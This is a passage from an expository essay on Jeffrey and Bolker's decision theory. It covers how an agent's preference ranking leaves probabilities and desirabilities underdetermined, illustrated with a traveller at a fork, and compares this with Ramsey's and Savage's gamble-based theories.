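so it is zero for propositions of desirability u, positive for worse ones and negative for better ones. If u lies strictly between the best and the worst, this measure takes both signs and cannot lie in the cone. Broome shows that as u runs through the range of V, these measures trace a line from the edge of the cone of positive measures to the edge of the corresponding cone of negative ones. The wedge is what the levels leave over. The further desirability extends in both directions, the narrower the wedge becomes, and if it extends without limit both upwards and downwards, the wedge closes to the single ray through P. The agent then has only one probability. In his notes for the 1998 symposium on *The Logic of Decision*,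 Bolker sorted the two kinds of uniqueness in this way: an overlap of one dimension gives the classic kind, and an overlap of two dimensions gives the weird kind.

In a footnote, London and Mohseni describe the representation as unique up to a positive affine change of utility (a new zero and unit) and a compensating change in the scale of probability. This leaves out the shear and the rotation. Their description is correct when the overlap is a single ray, but not for an agent like the traveller.

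### What impartiality contributes

The symposium notes also use the measures uP − Q to explain what the impartiality axiom does. Bolker wrote J(x, A) for the value of A at level x, naming the function after Jeffrey, and asked what happens if one keeps J and forgets P and Q. Suppose we have only a signed measure for each level x, and its value for any given proposition rises with x. Define the desirability of A as the level at which J(x, A) is zero. If A is better than B and the two exclude each other, then the value for "A or B" is 0 plus something positive at A's level and 0 plus something negative at B's level, so it is zero somewhere in between, as averaging requires. Conversely, by Bolker's theorem, every desirability that averages has this form.

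Averaging alone, then, does not produce a probability, because a proposition's weight could vary with what it is combined with. Suppose A, B, C and D are mutually exclusive. A and B are neutral, with J(x, A) = 0.2x and J(x, B) = 0.185x + 0.05x², while C is good, with J(x, C) = 0.2(x − 0.6), and D is bad, with J(x, D) = 0.2(x + 0.6). "A or C" and "B or C" both have desirability 0.3, so A and B are equally probable by the test in the impartiality axiom. But "A or D" has desirability −0.3, and "B or D" about −0.325. Combining D with B raises desirability less than combining it with A, as though B were less probable than A.

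The trouble comes from the x² term, which introduces a third measure that is not a combination of the other two. The impartiality axiom excludes this. Bolker's notes describe the axiom as equivalent to J having the form xP − Q, and so to all the level measures lying in one plane. He compared it to Euclid's parallel postulate and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". This equivalence answers part of Broome's complaint by showing exactly what the axiom is for, but it doesn't make the axiom more compelling as a rule for preferences. Bolker ended this part of the notes by asking what a three-dimensional span would mean, and left the question open.

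### Why no other transformations work

Any two representations of the same preferences must be related by Bolker's equations. To see why, let the representations be (P, V) and (P′, V′), with products Q and Q′, and suppose the agent is not indifferent between all propositions.

For any desirability level u strictly between the best and the worst, the propositions with V = u are ranked equally, so the second representation also gives them all one desirability, u′. The measures uP − Q and u′P′ − Q′ are therefore zero for exactly the same propositions.

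If two measures M and N on an atomless algebra each take both positive and negative values, and are zero on the same propositions, then they are proportional. Suppose A and B are mutually exclusive, with M(A) = 3 and M(B) = −2. By Liapounoff's theorem, A has a part on which M and N both have two-thirds of their values for A. The disjunction of this part with B has an M-value of 2 − 2 = 0, so its N-value is also zero. Hence ⅔N(A) = −N(B), and the ratio N/M is the same for A as for B. To extend this to all propositions, divide the possibilities into a region where M is never negative and a region where it is never positive. Comparing parts of one region with the whole of the other shows that N is the same multiple of M everywhere.

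So uP − Q = k(u′P′ − Q′) for some number k. Doing this again at another level w gives wP − Q = m(w′P′ − Q′). Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

(u − w)P = k(u′P′ − Q′) − m(w′P′ − Q′).

This makes P, and therefore Q, a combination of P′ and Q′. The two representations span the same plane, so P′ and Q′ are also combinations of P and Q, with the same four coefficients for every proposition. Bolker's two equations express P′ and Q′ in this way. The determinant must be positive because both representations give the same order, and the other two conditions only require P′ to be a probability.

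The argument requires that we can divide propositions into parts of whatever size we need. Alspach's *Level Sets and the Uniqueness of Measures* proves a related result about positive measures. If the values of such a measure fill an interval, then knowing which sets have equal measure determines it up to a constant factor. This can fail if there are atoms, which are possibilities that can't be divided. If the atoms have sizes 1, 1/3, 1/9 and so on, no two different collections of them have the same total, so there are no equalities from which to infer the sizes. The same difficulty arises with Ana's grant if we don't divide the possibilities further than full award, partial award and rejection. None of her seven propositions has desirability 20, so the measure 20P − Q isn't zero on any of them, and we have no zeros to compare with anyone else's.

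## What the transformation can change and what it cannot

Once T has desirability 0, two representations of the same ranking can differ only in c and in the unit of desirability. How far an agent's probabilities can vary therefore depends on the range of c, which depends on how good and how bad her prospects can get.

### The limits on c

Suppose an agent's desirabilities run from −i at the bottom to s at the top. The transformation multiplies each probability by 1 + cV, and this factor has to stay positive. When c is positive, the factor is smallest for the worst news, where it is 1 − ci, so c must be less than 1/i. When c is negative, the factor is smallest for the best news, where it is 1 + cs, so c must be greater than −1/s. Together these give

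−1/s < c < 1/i.

Ana's desirabilities for the grant run from −30 to 30, so her c lies between −1/30 and 1/30. Ben's run from −60 to 20, so his c lies between −1/20 and 1/60. Both ranges have width 1/15 and cover the same representations. The transformation with c = 1/60 turns Ana's numbers into Ben's, so starting from Ben's numbers instead of Ana's only lowers every value of c by 1/60.

For the traveller at the fork, s and i are both 1, and c lies between −1 and 1. The table gives the limiting probabilities of some of her propositions as c approaches each of these bounds. The "city world" contains the city and the badlands, and the "village world" contains the village and the swamp.

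| Proposition | Q | P as c nears −1 | P at c = 0 | P as c nears 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Village | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Swamp | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Badlands | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Left path | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| City or village | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| City world | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The city can have any probability strictly between 0 and 0.5. The city and the badlands together make up the city world, which is neutral and keeps its probability of 0.5, so the city can gain probability only from the badlands.

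Since P′(A) = P(A) + cQ(A), the width of each interval is the absolute value of Q(A) multiplied by 1/s + 1/i, a sum that equals 2 for the traveller. So although Q has no obvious counterpart in anyone's feelings, its size is proportional to how much a proposition's probability can vary without changing the ranking. "City or village" has the widest interval because it combines all the good news.

The probabilities can't move through their intervals independently, because a single c governs them all.

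Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, found the same pattern in a setting closer to Savage's theory. They fix one act and a finite list of consequences, and assume that nothing else affects how desirable an event is. The probability distributions that fit a given ranking then form a straight segment, and at each end some consequence has probability zero. In their example, three equally likely consequences have utilities 0, 1/2 and 1. The segment runs from (2/3, 1/3, 0) to (0, 1/3, 2/3), and the middle consequence stays at 1/3 because it is neutral.

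They order the segment by optimism. One set of probabilities is more optimistic than another if, for every pair of consequences, it makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Increasing c always has this effect, because it raises the factor 1 + cV for the better consequence relative to the factor for the worse one. So c measures optimism, but only relatively, because no representation is the neutral starting point.

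### Whether the endpoints count

The traveller cannot have c = −1, because the city's desirability reaches the upper limit of 1, so its new probability would be 0. Suppose instead that her best prospects had desirabilities of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it. Then 1 − V would be positive for every proposition, and c = −1 would be allowed. The new desirabilities would be V/(1 − V), which turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 9, 99 and 999, so the new scale would have no upper limit.

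The reverse is also possible. Suppose a prize of M thousand pounds has desirability M, and there is no largest prize. If we replace M by M/(1 + M), prizes of 1, 9 and 99 thousand have desirabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, and no prize reaches 1. To compensate, we multiply each prize's probability by 1 + M and then scale all the probabilities down so that they add up to 1. An agent with the original desirabilities and probabilities values every extra thousand pounds equally. An agent with the new ones hardly cares about the difference between a large prize and a huge one, but thinks large prizes are much more likely than the first agent does. Both agents rank all propositions about the prize in the same order.

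Broome concludes that desirabilities unbounded on one side are not unusual and need not represent anything extremely desirable. Joyce's stricter condition on 1 + cV allows a transformation from an unbounded scale to a bounded one, but not the reverse. This doesn't contradict Broome, because Joyce's theorem, as he states it, gives only a sufficient condition.

### Desirability without limits in both directions

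If desirability is unbounded both above and below, c must be 0, so the wedge in the plane of measures narrows to a single ray. The agent's probability is then unique, and the transformation can change only the zero and unit of her desirability scale.

The absence of any limit on desirability, upper or lower, is a feature of the preferences themselves, but a limit on one side isn't, since it can appear or disappear with a change of representation. Preferences are *unbounded* if desirability has no upper or lower limit in any representation, and *bounded* otherwise.

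Unbounded preferences are hard to describe without mentioning numbers. They can't have a best or a worst proposition, but bounded preferences can lack both too. For example, desirabilities might fill the interval between −1 and 1 without reaching either end. Setting c = 1 then removes the lower limit but leaves an upper limit of 1/2, while c = −1 removes the upper limit but leaves a lower limit of −1/2. No value of c removes both. Broome complains that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey explained what else unbounded preferences must have. Jeffrey gave a necessary and sufficient condition, but Broome finds it "intuitively opaque". This matters to him because he relies on unbounded preferences in a theorem about combining several people's preferences, and whether such preferences are common is hard to judge.

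In one of Broome's constructions, a number x between 0 and 1 comes up at random, with every value equally likely, and its desirability is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). Desirability then has no upper or lower limit, and its average is 0. The news that x is in the upper half of the range has desirability 1.39. For the top thousandth it is about 7.9, and for the top millionth about 14.8. The corresponding news about the bottom of the range is equally bad. Unbounded preferences can therefore look quite moderate, because there are always better prospects, but their probability falls much faster than their desirability rises.

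In the same example, the probabilities are unique only if we include the agent's preferences about extremely unlikely propositions. To rule out c = 0.01, we need some news worse than −100, and the only propositions that bad have probabilities below about 10⁻⁴³. If we considered only propositions with a probability of at least one in a million, c could be anywhere between about −0.068 and 0.068, and the probability of the upper half could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.55. This is still much less freedom than the traveller has.

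### Whether preferences should be unbounded

Joyce thinks there are compelling reasons never to have unbounded preferences, and gives the St Petersburg paradox as an example. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, you receive a prize with desirability 2ⁿ. The chance of this is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible prize adds 1 to the expected desirability of the game, and the total is infinite. Hájek's *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey* calls this "a notorious problem for decision theory". If the prizes are money, one can avoid the problem by supposing that extra money matters less and less. Joyce rules out this reply by measuring the prizes in utility. The game is then possible only if there is no upper limit on how desirable a prize can be.

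In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, however, nobody can construct the St Petersburg game just by attaching chosen probabilities to prizes. Broome points out that every prospect keeps the probability the agent already gives it, so the theory can allow unbounded desirabilities where other theories must exclude them. In the logarithmic example, the best news with an average desirability of 8 has a probability of about 0.0009, whereas a prize that good must have a probability of 1/8 in the St Petersburg game. Jeffrey evidently saw a connection, since one chapter of *The Logic of Decision*, "Boundedness; Causality", begins with the paradox and then treats gambles as causal relationships.

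Broome shows that unbounded preferences can satisfy the axioms, which is compatible with Joyce's doubt about whether a rational person should have them. I think that doubt still stands. Suppose an agent gives even a tiny probability p to playing a real St Petersburg game. The prize after n tosses has probability p/2ⁿ and desirability 2ⁿ, so it adds p to Q, and the infinitely many prizes make Q infinite. The averaging axiom rules this out. To keep unbounded preferences, she would have to be certain that no one will ever run such a game for prizes she values in this way, and it seems odd for her desires to require such certainty. If Joyce is right, a rational agent's preferences are always bounded, and non-uniqueness will be, in his words, "the order of the day".

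### Probabilities that stay the same

Even bounded preferences determine some probabilities completely, since neutral propositions, such as the traveller's two worlds, keep theirs for every c.

Liapounoff's theorem implies that there is a neutral proposition for every probability between 0 and 1. Familiar examples are the results of tossing coins the traveller doesn't care about. Her ranking therefore determines that two heads in a row have a probability of 0.25. But it doesn't determine whether she is more confident of two heads or of reaching the city. Both have a probability of 0.25 at the start, but at c = 0.5 the probability of reaching the city is 0.375, while that of two heads is still 0.25.

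Away from the neutral level, the ranking fixes the ratio of the probabilities of any two equally ranked propositions. If V(A) = V(B), the transformation multiplies P(A) and P(B) by the same number, so P(A)/P(B) doesn't change. In an example from Samet and Schmeidler, Eve has submitted a paper to a journal, which may accept it, ask for a revision or reject it. One of two editors, Alice or Bob, handles the paper. Eve cares only about the decision, so an acceptance from Alice is exactly as good as one from Bob. Her ranking therefore fixes the probability that Alice handled the paper given that the journal accepted it, and likewise for a revision and for a rejection, but it doesn't fix the probability of acceptance.

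In Bolker's setting, we can picture the transformation as moving probability between levels of desirability without changing how it is divided within a level. This holds at every level, not only for a list of final consequences.

### Four desirabilities and the cross-ratio

On a temperature scale, two values determine all the others, but Jeffrey's theory requires three. If we set the traveller's city at 1 and T at 0, the other desirabilities are not determined until we also choose a value for the badlands.

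So there should be a quantity involving four desirabilities that never changes. It is the cross-ratio:

[V(A) − V(C)] × [V(B) − V(D)] / ([V(A) − V(D)] × [V(B) − V(C)]).

With the unit a = 1, the transformation divides the gap in desirability between any two propositions by the product of their 1 + cV factors. A, B, C and D each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so all these factors cancel. A different unit multiplies every gap by the same number, which also cancels.

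The desirabilities of the traveller's city, village, swamp and badlands, taken in that order, have a cross-ratio of (1.5 × 1.5)/(2 × 1) = 1.125. At c = 0.5 the desirabilities become 0.667, 0.4, −0.667 and −2, and the cross-ratio is (1.333 × 2.4)/(2.667 × 1.067), which is again 1.125. Perspective drawings also preserve the cross-ratio of four marks on a straight line, although they change the distances between them and the ratios of those distances.

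### The exact trade-off

The cross-ratio involves only desirabilities. To see how probability and desirability compensate for each other, we need a quantity that combines them:

P(A) × P(B) × [V(B) − V(A)].

This is the area of the parallelogram made by the arrows for A and B. A permitted transformation multiplies all such areas by the same positive number, which is 1 when a = 1. For the city and the village, for example, the area starts at 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.03125. At c = 0.5 their probabilities are 0.375 and 0.3125, the gap between their desirabilities is 0.267, and the area is still 0.03125.

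So the gap in desirability between two propositions can grow only if the product of their probabilities shrinks in the same proportion. The gap between the swamp and the badlands began equal to the gap between the city and the village. At c = 0.5 the first gap is five times the second, because the product of the probabilities is now 0.0234 for the swamp and the badlands, one fifth of the 0.1172 for the city and the village.

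If B is T, the product reduces to −P(A)V(A), or −Q(A). The constancy of Q when a = 1 is therefore a special case in which we compare a proposition with T, which conveys no news.

The converse also holds. Suppose every product for one pair of probabilities and desirabilities is the same positive multiple of the corresponding product for another pair. Since all the probabilities are positive, each product has the same sign as V(B) − V(A), so the two pairs agree about which of any two propositions is better. Two pairs therefore represent the same preferences if and only if their products agree up to a choice of unit.

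Samet and Schmeidler reach an equivalent result for consequences listed in order. Take three neighbouring ones, which we can call bad, middling and good. They show that

(gain from middling to good)/(gain from bad to middling) × P(good)/P(bad)

is the same in every representation. This is the ratio of two of our products, since the probability of the middling consequence cancels. In their example the gains are equal and so are the probabilities, so the result is 1. Another representation has probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 and utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1. The ratio of the gains is then 1/3 and the ratio of the probabilities is 3, and the result is again 1.

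An agent is called more content when improvements at the top matter less to her compared with improvements lower down. The theorem is that an increase in optimism always comes with an increase in contentment. A person who expects good things but would gain little from them can have the same preference ranking as someone who thinks them less likely but would gain more from them.

### Which proposition is likelier

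The transformation can reverse comparisons of probability, even when the difference is large. The city and the swamp are equally likely at c = 0, but the city is twice as likely as the swamp at c = 0.5, and the swamp is two and a half times as likely as the city at c = −0.5. The left path is twice as likely as the badlands at c = 0, but the badlands are likelier than the whole left path when c is below −2/3. At c = −0.8, for example, the badlands have probability 0.45 and the left path has probability 0.4.

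Some comparisons do hold in every representation. The difference between two probabilities is

P′(A) − P′(B) = P(A) − P(B) + c[Q(A) − Q(B)].

This is linear in c, so if it is positive at both ends of the permitted range, it is positive everywhere in between. The left path and the village both have a Q of 0.125, so the left path is always more likely than the village by 0.25, although neither proposition implies the other. But Joyce notes that bounded preferences always leave some pairs of propositions uncompared in this way. This matters for what someone could learn about an agent's beliefs from her choices.

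Comparisons between differences in desirability are just as unstable. We might want to ask whether the traveller cares more about reaching the city instead of the village or about avoiding the badlands in favour of the swamp. At c = 0 the two gaps are equal. The second gap divided by the first is

(1 + c)(1 + c/2) / [(1 − c)(1 − c/2)],

which approaches 0 as c nears −1 and grows without limit as c nears 1. So every positive ratio is possible, and her preferences give no answer to the question. Her ranking of the four places is clear, but it doesn't determine how strong one preference is compared with another.

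### Two paths and two worlds

The most surprising change concerns evidence. The traveller began with no reason to connect her path with the kind of world she is in. Each path was equally likely in each world, so learning that she would go left told her nothing about which world it was. At c = 0.5 this is no longer true. If she goes left, the probability of the city world is

P′(city)/P′(left path) = 0.375/0.5625 = 0.667,

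and if she goes right, it is

P′(badlands)/P′(right path) = 0.125/0.4375 = 0.286.

Each world still has an overall probability of 0.5, because both worlds are neutral, but her path is now evidence about which world she is in. A negative c reverses the direction of this evidence. At c = −0.5, the probability of the city world is 0.286 if she goes left and 0.667 if she goes right.

These beliefs can be understood fairly naturally as the traveller's expectations about how well she will choose. Going left is better in the city world, and going right is better in the village world. At c = 0.5 she thinks she has a 75% chance of taking the better path if she is in the city world and a 62.5% chance if she is in the village world. She believes she has a knack for choosing well, even though she cannot see which world she is in. At c = −0.5 she expects to choose badly in either world. She doesn't have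 to think that her steps *cause* the world to be one way or the other.

These changes don't affect which path she prefers. At c = 0.5, going right offers good odds of reaching the village, but the badlands have become so undesirable that she would still rather go left.

Independence can survive, but only in special cases. If A and B are independent at the start, they remain independent after a transformation with a non-zero c only if

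V(A and B) = V(A) + V(B) + cV(A)V(B).

For this to hold at every permitted c, at least one of the two must be neutral and make no difference to the desirability of the other. A coin toss that the traveller doesn't care about meets this condition, so it remains independent of where she ends up. Her path and her world don't meet it, because the city world, though neutral on its own, raises the desirability of going left from 0.25 to 1.

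### Is the loss of independence a defect?

When the traveller's example first appeared online, one reader questioned this part of it, asking what rule assigns probabilities to the traveller's own actions, why her decision should depend on them, and how her actions could become correlated with hidden facts. The author replied that the probabilities of the actions could be anything without affecting the decision. The author agreed that the correlation was weird, but considered it a counterintuitive fact about Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms rather than a mistake.

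That reply is correct as long as the probabilities of the worlds *given* each action stay the same. But the probabilities of the actions also affect what the transformation can change. Suppose the traveller is already 90% sure she will go left, and still considers her path and her world independent. T then has a desirability of 0.2 on the original scale, because the city and the swamp are now much more likely than the other two places. If we reset T to 0, the city world has a desirability of 0.6 and the village world −0.6. Since neither is neutral any more, their probabilities can change too. At c = 0.5, the city world's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.65. The worlds kept their probabilities in the original example only because she was completely undecided about her path.

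Another reader's objection seems better to me. If the traveller thinks that both worlds are equally likely and that her action has no bearing on which one she is in, then "left in the city world" and "left in the village world" must have the same probability. Their probabilities are 0.25 × (1 + c) and 0.25 × (1 − c/2), which are equal only when c = 0, so this constraint removes the freedom entirely. In this example, independence alone would also give c = 0. But the constraint comes from what we have assumed about her beliefs, not from her ranking of propositions.

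One could avoid the problem by assigning no probabilities to acts, so that nothing could be correlated with them. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that an agent can have beliefs about what she will do, and that a theory should be able to represent them. Some correlations between acts and the world are also reasonable. Someone whose twin thinks just as she does has good reason to treat her own choice as evidence about her twin's. A theory that can describe this case must allow such correlations, so it can't exclude the transformed traveller merely because her beliefs are unusual.

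The more serious worry is about the agent's decision rule. The same exposition separates Jeffrey and Bolker's framework from the decision rules one can use within it. Evidential decision theory recommends the most desirable act, and the transformation preserves this recommendation because it preserves the order of desirabilities. But the transformation can change the recommendation of causal decision theory, which evaluates an act without treating it as evidence about things the act cannot influence.

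To see this, suppose the left path leads to the same quiet inn, with a desirability of 0.1, in both worlds. The right path leads to a pleasant town in one world and to the badlands in the other. All four possibilities are equally likely at the start. In this example, c can be anything between −1.25 and 1, and the table shows what happens when c = −1.

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
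| Inn, in the town's world | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Inn, in the badlands' world | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Town | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Badlands | 0.25 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With the original numbers, evidential and causal decision theory both favour the inn. Its value is 0.1, while the right path's value is the average of 0.8 and −1, which is −0.1. After the transformation, the right path's desirability is (0.05 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.5)/0.55 = −0.091, so evidential decision theory still favours the inn. But a causal decision theorist ignores the evidence that going right would provide and uses the overall probabilities of the worlds, 0.275 for the town's world and 0.725 for the badlands' world. She values the right path at 0.275 × 4 − 0.725 × 0.5 = 0.74, so she now prefers it to the inn.

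Whether the loss of independence is a defect depends on what we want the ranking for. If an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, the loss doesn't affect her choice. If she chooses by what her acts would bring about, two representations of the same ranking can lead her to choose different acts, so she needs more information about her beliefs than her ranking of news provides.

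## Why theories built on gambles fix a single probability

An agent's ranking of news does not determine c, but two older theories of belief and desire derive exactly one probability from her preferences. Frank Ramsey sketched one in 1926, and Leonard Savage published the other in 1954. In both, the agent must rank gambles as well as the prospects she thinks she faces, and a gamble can attach any outcome to any event.

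In Savage's terms, the traveller at the fork has two states (the two worlds) and four outcomes (the places she might reach). An act assigns an outcome to each state. The left path is "city in the first world, swamp in the second", and the right path is "badlands in the first, village in the second". There are sixteen ways to assign one of the four places to each world, so fourteen acts, such as "city in both worlds", correspond to no path. Savage's theory requires her to rank these too.

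### A coin that decides the destination

To see why the extra gambles matter, suppose someone tosses a fair coin that the traveller doesn't care about. The proposition "city and heads, or badlands and tails", which she already ranks, is level with T for every permitted c. At c = 0.5, for example, the city is worth 0.667 and the badlands −2, but she thinks the city is three times as likely, so the two parts cancel.

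Suppose instead that the coin *determines* where she goes, the city on heads and the badlands on tails. Each place then has a probability of 1/2, however likely she thought it before. At c = 0 this gamble is worth 0, but at c = 0.5 it is worth (0.667 − 2)/2 = −0.667. If she is indifferent between the gamble and a neutral prospect, we can rule out c = 0.5, and if she prefers the neutral prospect, we can rule out c = 0.

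A biased coin would measure c directly. If it sends her to the city with probability p, the gamble is level with a neutral prospect when

p/(1 + c) = (1 − p)/(1 − c), or p = (1 + c)/2.

A traveller who needs a 75% chance of the city before she will risk the badlands has c = 0.5. Since her ranking of news already determines the coin's probabilities, the gamble adds only the link between the coin and the destination. Propositions joined by "or" keep their own probabilities, but in a gamble, as Broome explains, each outcome takes on the probability of the event we attach it to.

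### Ramsey's method

Ramsey left out many details of his method, which Bradley (2004) reconstructs in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*. The method assumes that the agent values "X if P, Y if not P" at the average of the values of X with P and Y without P, weighted by her degree of belief in P. Ramsey wanted to know how one could measure belief if people chose in this way, and was not trying to prove that they do.

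Ramsey began by looking for a proposition that works something like a fair coin. It must make no difference to how much the agent wants anything else, and Ramsey called such a proposition ethically neutral. This is a stronger condition than being as desirable as T, and the traveller's city world doesn't meet it. Suppose P is ethically neutral and the traveller is indifferent between "city if P, badlands if not" and "badlands if P, city if not". Since she prefers the city to the badlands, she must think P exactly as likely as not.

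With such a P, one can compare differences in desirability. She might be offered a choice between "city if P, badlands if not" and "village if P, swamp if not". Since both halves of each gamble have equal weight, she prefers the first gamble exactly when the city's desirability exceeds the village's by more than the swamp's exceeds the badlands'. Her ranking of news did not determine which difference was larger. At c = 0 the gambles are equally good, but at c = 0.5 the first is worth −0.667 and the second −0.133, so she takes the second.

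Comparing differences is enough to build a scale. We assign numbers to two outcomes, find a prospect halfway between them, and then keep halving the intervals. Degrees of belief come last. Suppose the city is at 1, the village at 0.5 and the badlands at −1, and the traveller is indifferent between the village for certain and "city if it rains tonight, badlands if not". Rain makes no difference to how good either place is, so her degree of belief in rain is

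(0.5 − (−1)) / (1 − (−1)) = 0.75.

The same calculation would work for any other proposition, provided that we can find suitable outcomes with which to bet on it.

### Savage's test for equally likely events

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, obtains the probabilities before the utilities. He was interested in beliefs that affect what people do, so he didn't want to ask people directly which of two events they thought more likely. In his example, someone has just taken a brown egg and a white egg from the icebox. We ask him to pick one and promise him a dollar if it is good. Whatever happens, we'll replace both eggs with good ones. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one.

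The replacement matters, because otherwise he would have a reason other than the dollar to hope that a particular egg was good. In general, the test for two events A and B goes as follows:

1. Choose two outcomes, a prize and something worse.
2. Let one gamble give the prize if A happens and the worse outcome if it doesn't.
3. Let another give the prize if B happens and the worse outcome if it doesn't.
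4. If the agent is indifferent between the gambles, A and B are equally likely for her. Otherwise the event she would rather bet on is likelier.

If she values gambles by their expected utility, the first gamble exceeds the second by

[P(A) − P(B)] × [u(prize) − u(worse outcome)].

The second factor is positive, so her preference depends only on which event she thinks is more likely. One of Savage's axioms, P4, requires this preference to be the same for every prize. Savage admits that someone might change his guess when the prize rises from a penny to a dollar, because a penny wasn't worth much thought. He sets this aside by pretending that thinking takes no effort.

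Comparisons alone don't give numbers, but suppose the agent is sure that some coin is fair. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, all equally likely for her. If she prefers betting that the brown egg is good to betting on any 716 of these sequences, but doesn't prefer it to betting on 717, then her probability that the egg is good is between 0.699 and 0.701. More tosses narrow the interval, and in the limit only one number remains. Savage uses an axiom that doesn't mention coins to divide the possibilities into many nearly equal parts in much the same way, and he proves that exactly one probability agrees with the agent's bets.

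For the numbers to add up properly, her preferences must also satisfy what Savage called the sure-thing principle. A businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election, and would also buy it if the Democrats won, should buy it without waiting for the result. In the formal version, if two acts have the same outcomes whenever some event fails to happen, changing those outcomes in the same way for both acts doesn't affect which act she prefers. Adding the same consolation prize to two bets therefore cannot change which one she prefers.

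Some theories built on gambles use the independence axiom, which applies to mixtures of prospects in any proportions and which critics have attacked for decades. Broome points out that Jeffrey and Bolker need only a related but much weaker axiom, averaging, because their agent never combines prospects in arbitrary proportions.

### Gambles that nobody could offer

Many of the gambles are impossible. Broome's example is "fine weather tomorrow if this coin lands heads". A coin toss can't determine the weather, so an agent has to imagine different causal connections to rank this gamble. The traveller has to do the same when she imagines a coin that decides which place lies at the end of her road. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, she keeps her actual beliefs about what causes what, and Broome reports that Jeffrey considered this the theory's main advantage. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*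 quotes Bolker, who also thought it unreasonable to ask an agent for preferences about "events or lotteries he feels cannot occur".

Jeffrey objected more specifically that Ramsey's method may change the beliefs it is meant to measure. To persuade someone that we can make tomorrow sunny if a coin lands heads and snowy if it lands tails, we have to change her beliefs about the weather. Ramsey himself had worried that offering someone an ordinary bet might change her opinion, and Jeffrey argued that Ramsey's improved method has the same fault.

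Bradley replies that the agent doesn't have to believe in the gambles. We can ask her what she would prefer if they were reliable, and construct the measurement from her answers. This means giving up the idea that observed choices alone can measure belief. Bradley accepts this, and notes that a purely behavioural method would be "just as applicable to earthworms as to philosophers". Ramsey can accept it too, because he only denied that people can reliably introspect *how strongly* they believe something, not that they can judge what they would choose.

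Bradley's reply seems right about the measurement problem, since we can suppose that a coin controls the weather without believing it. But it is less convincing as an answer to Bolker. A traveller can have sound preferences about the roads in front of her without a settled view about such coins, and the reply doesn't show that she ought to have one.

Some gambles avoid this objection, since anyone can pay a dollar if an egg turns out to be good. But using money as the prize instead of the weather is not enough, because Savage's test also requires the prize to be equally good whichever event wins it. Otherwise, the difference in expected utility between the gambles is no longer a difference in probability times a difference in utility.

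### The same outcome in every state

Savage's theory includes *constant acts*, which have the same outcome in every state. He ranks one outcome above another when the agent prefers the constant act that yields it. His axiom P3 requires that learning that an event has happened never reverses this ranking, unless the agent treats the event as virtually impossible.

Savage considers an apparent counterexample. Someone going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. He prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if he learned that the picnic would not be near water. Savage answers that owning a bathing suit isn't really an outcome. The outcomes are things like "a refreshing swim with friends" and sitting on a beach with a useless racket while everyone else swims.

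Describing outcomes more fully helps with P3, but it makes the constant acts harder to accept. A constant act would have to provide the refreshing swim even if the picnic was nowhere near water. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, give the example of a traveller who chooses to fly and finds the flight cancelled. "Arrived by plane at such a time" is impossible in that state, yet Savage's theory requires that outcome, or one equally good, to be available there.

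Ramsey's proof that degrees of belief add up like probabilities needs something similar. It assumes that, for any level of value and any proposition P, there is a possible world of that value in which P is true and another in which P is false. Bradley shows that this conflicts with the rest of Ramsey's framework, and replaces it with the claim that, for any propositions P and Q, some further condition R makes "P and R" exactly as good as Q, on the idea that nothing is good or bad under all imaginable circumstances. This is plausible for picnics, but it fails for the traveller as we described her, because no further detail makes the badlands better, and so no version of them is as good as the city.

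Gaifman and Liu show that Savage could have assumed much less. If we consider only acts with finitely many outcomes, two constant acts, one better than the other, are enough to give a utility to every outcome that some act could actually produce. They argue that real decisions require no more than this. Joyce, one of several critics of constant acts they list, would rather keep Jeffrey's theory and thinks its lack of uniqueness "can be finessed" using the agent's judgements about which propositions are likelier.

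Gaifman and Liu's result removes most of the impossible outcomes, but two outcomes must still be available in every state. Another problem would remain even if every constant act were possible, because the same outcome can be more valuable in one state than in another.

### When money is worth more in one state

Suppose a householder lives beside a river that may flood next month. She is indifferent between winning £100 if it floods and winning £100 if it doesn't, and the same is true for every other prize. Savage's test says that she gives a flood a probability of 1/2. But she may think a flood is unlikely and need money much more if one happens. Both of the following descriptions fit her bets:

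| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Utility of £x in a flood | x | 2x |
| Probability of no flood | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Utility of £y without a flood | y | 2y/3 |
| Value of "£x if it floods, £y if not" | x/2 + y/2 | x/2 + y/2 |

The last row is the same in both columns, so no choice among money bets could distinguish the two descriptions. In the second description, a flood is a third as likely as no flood, but a pound is worth three times as much if there is a flood as it is if there isn't.

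Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives the general rule. For each state s, we can choose any positive number γ(s), multiply the state's probability by γ(s), and divide the utility of every outcome in that state by γ(s). We then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The householder's two descriptions differ by factors of 1/2 for a flood and 3/2 for no flood. Since the factors cancel in each state, every gamble keeps its place in the ranking.

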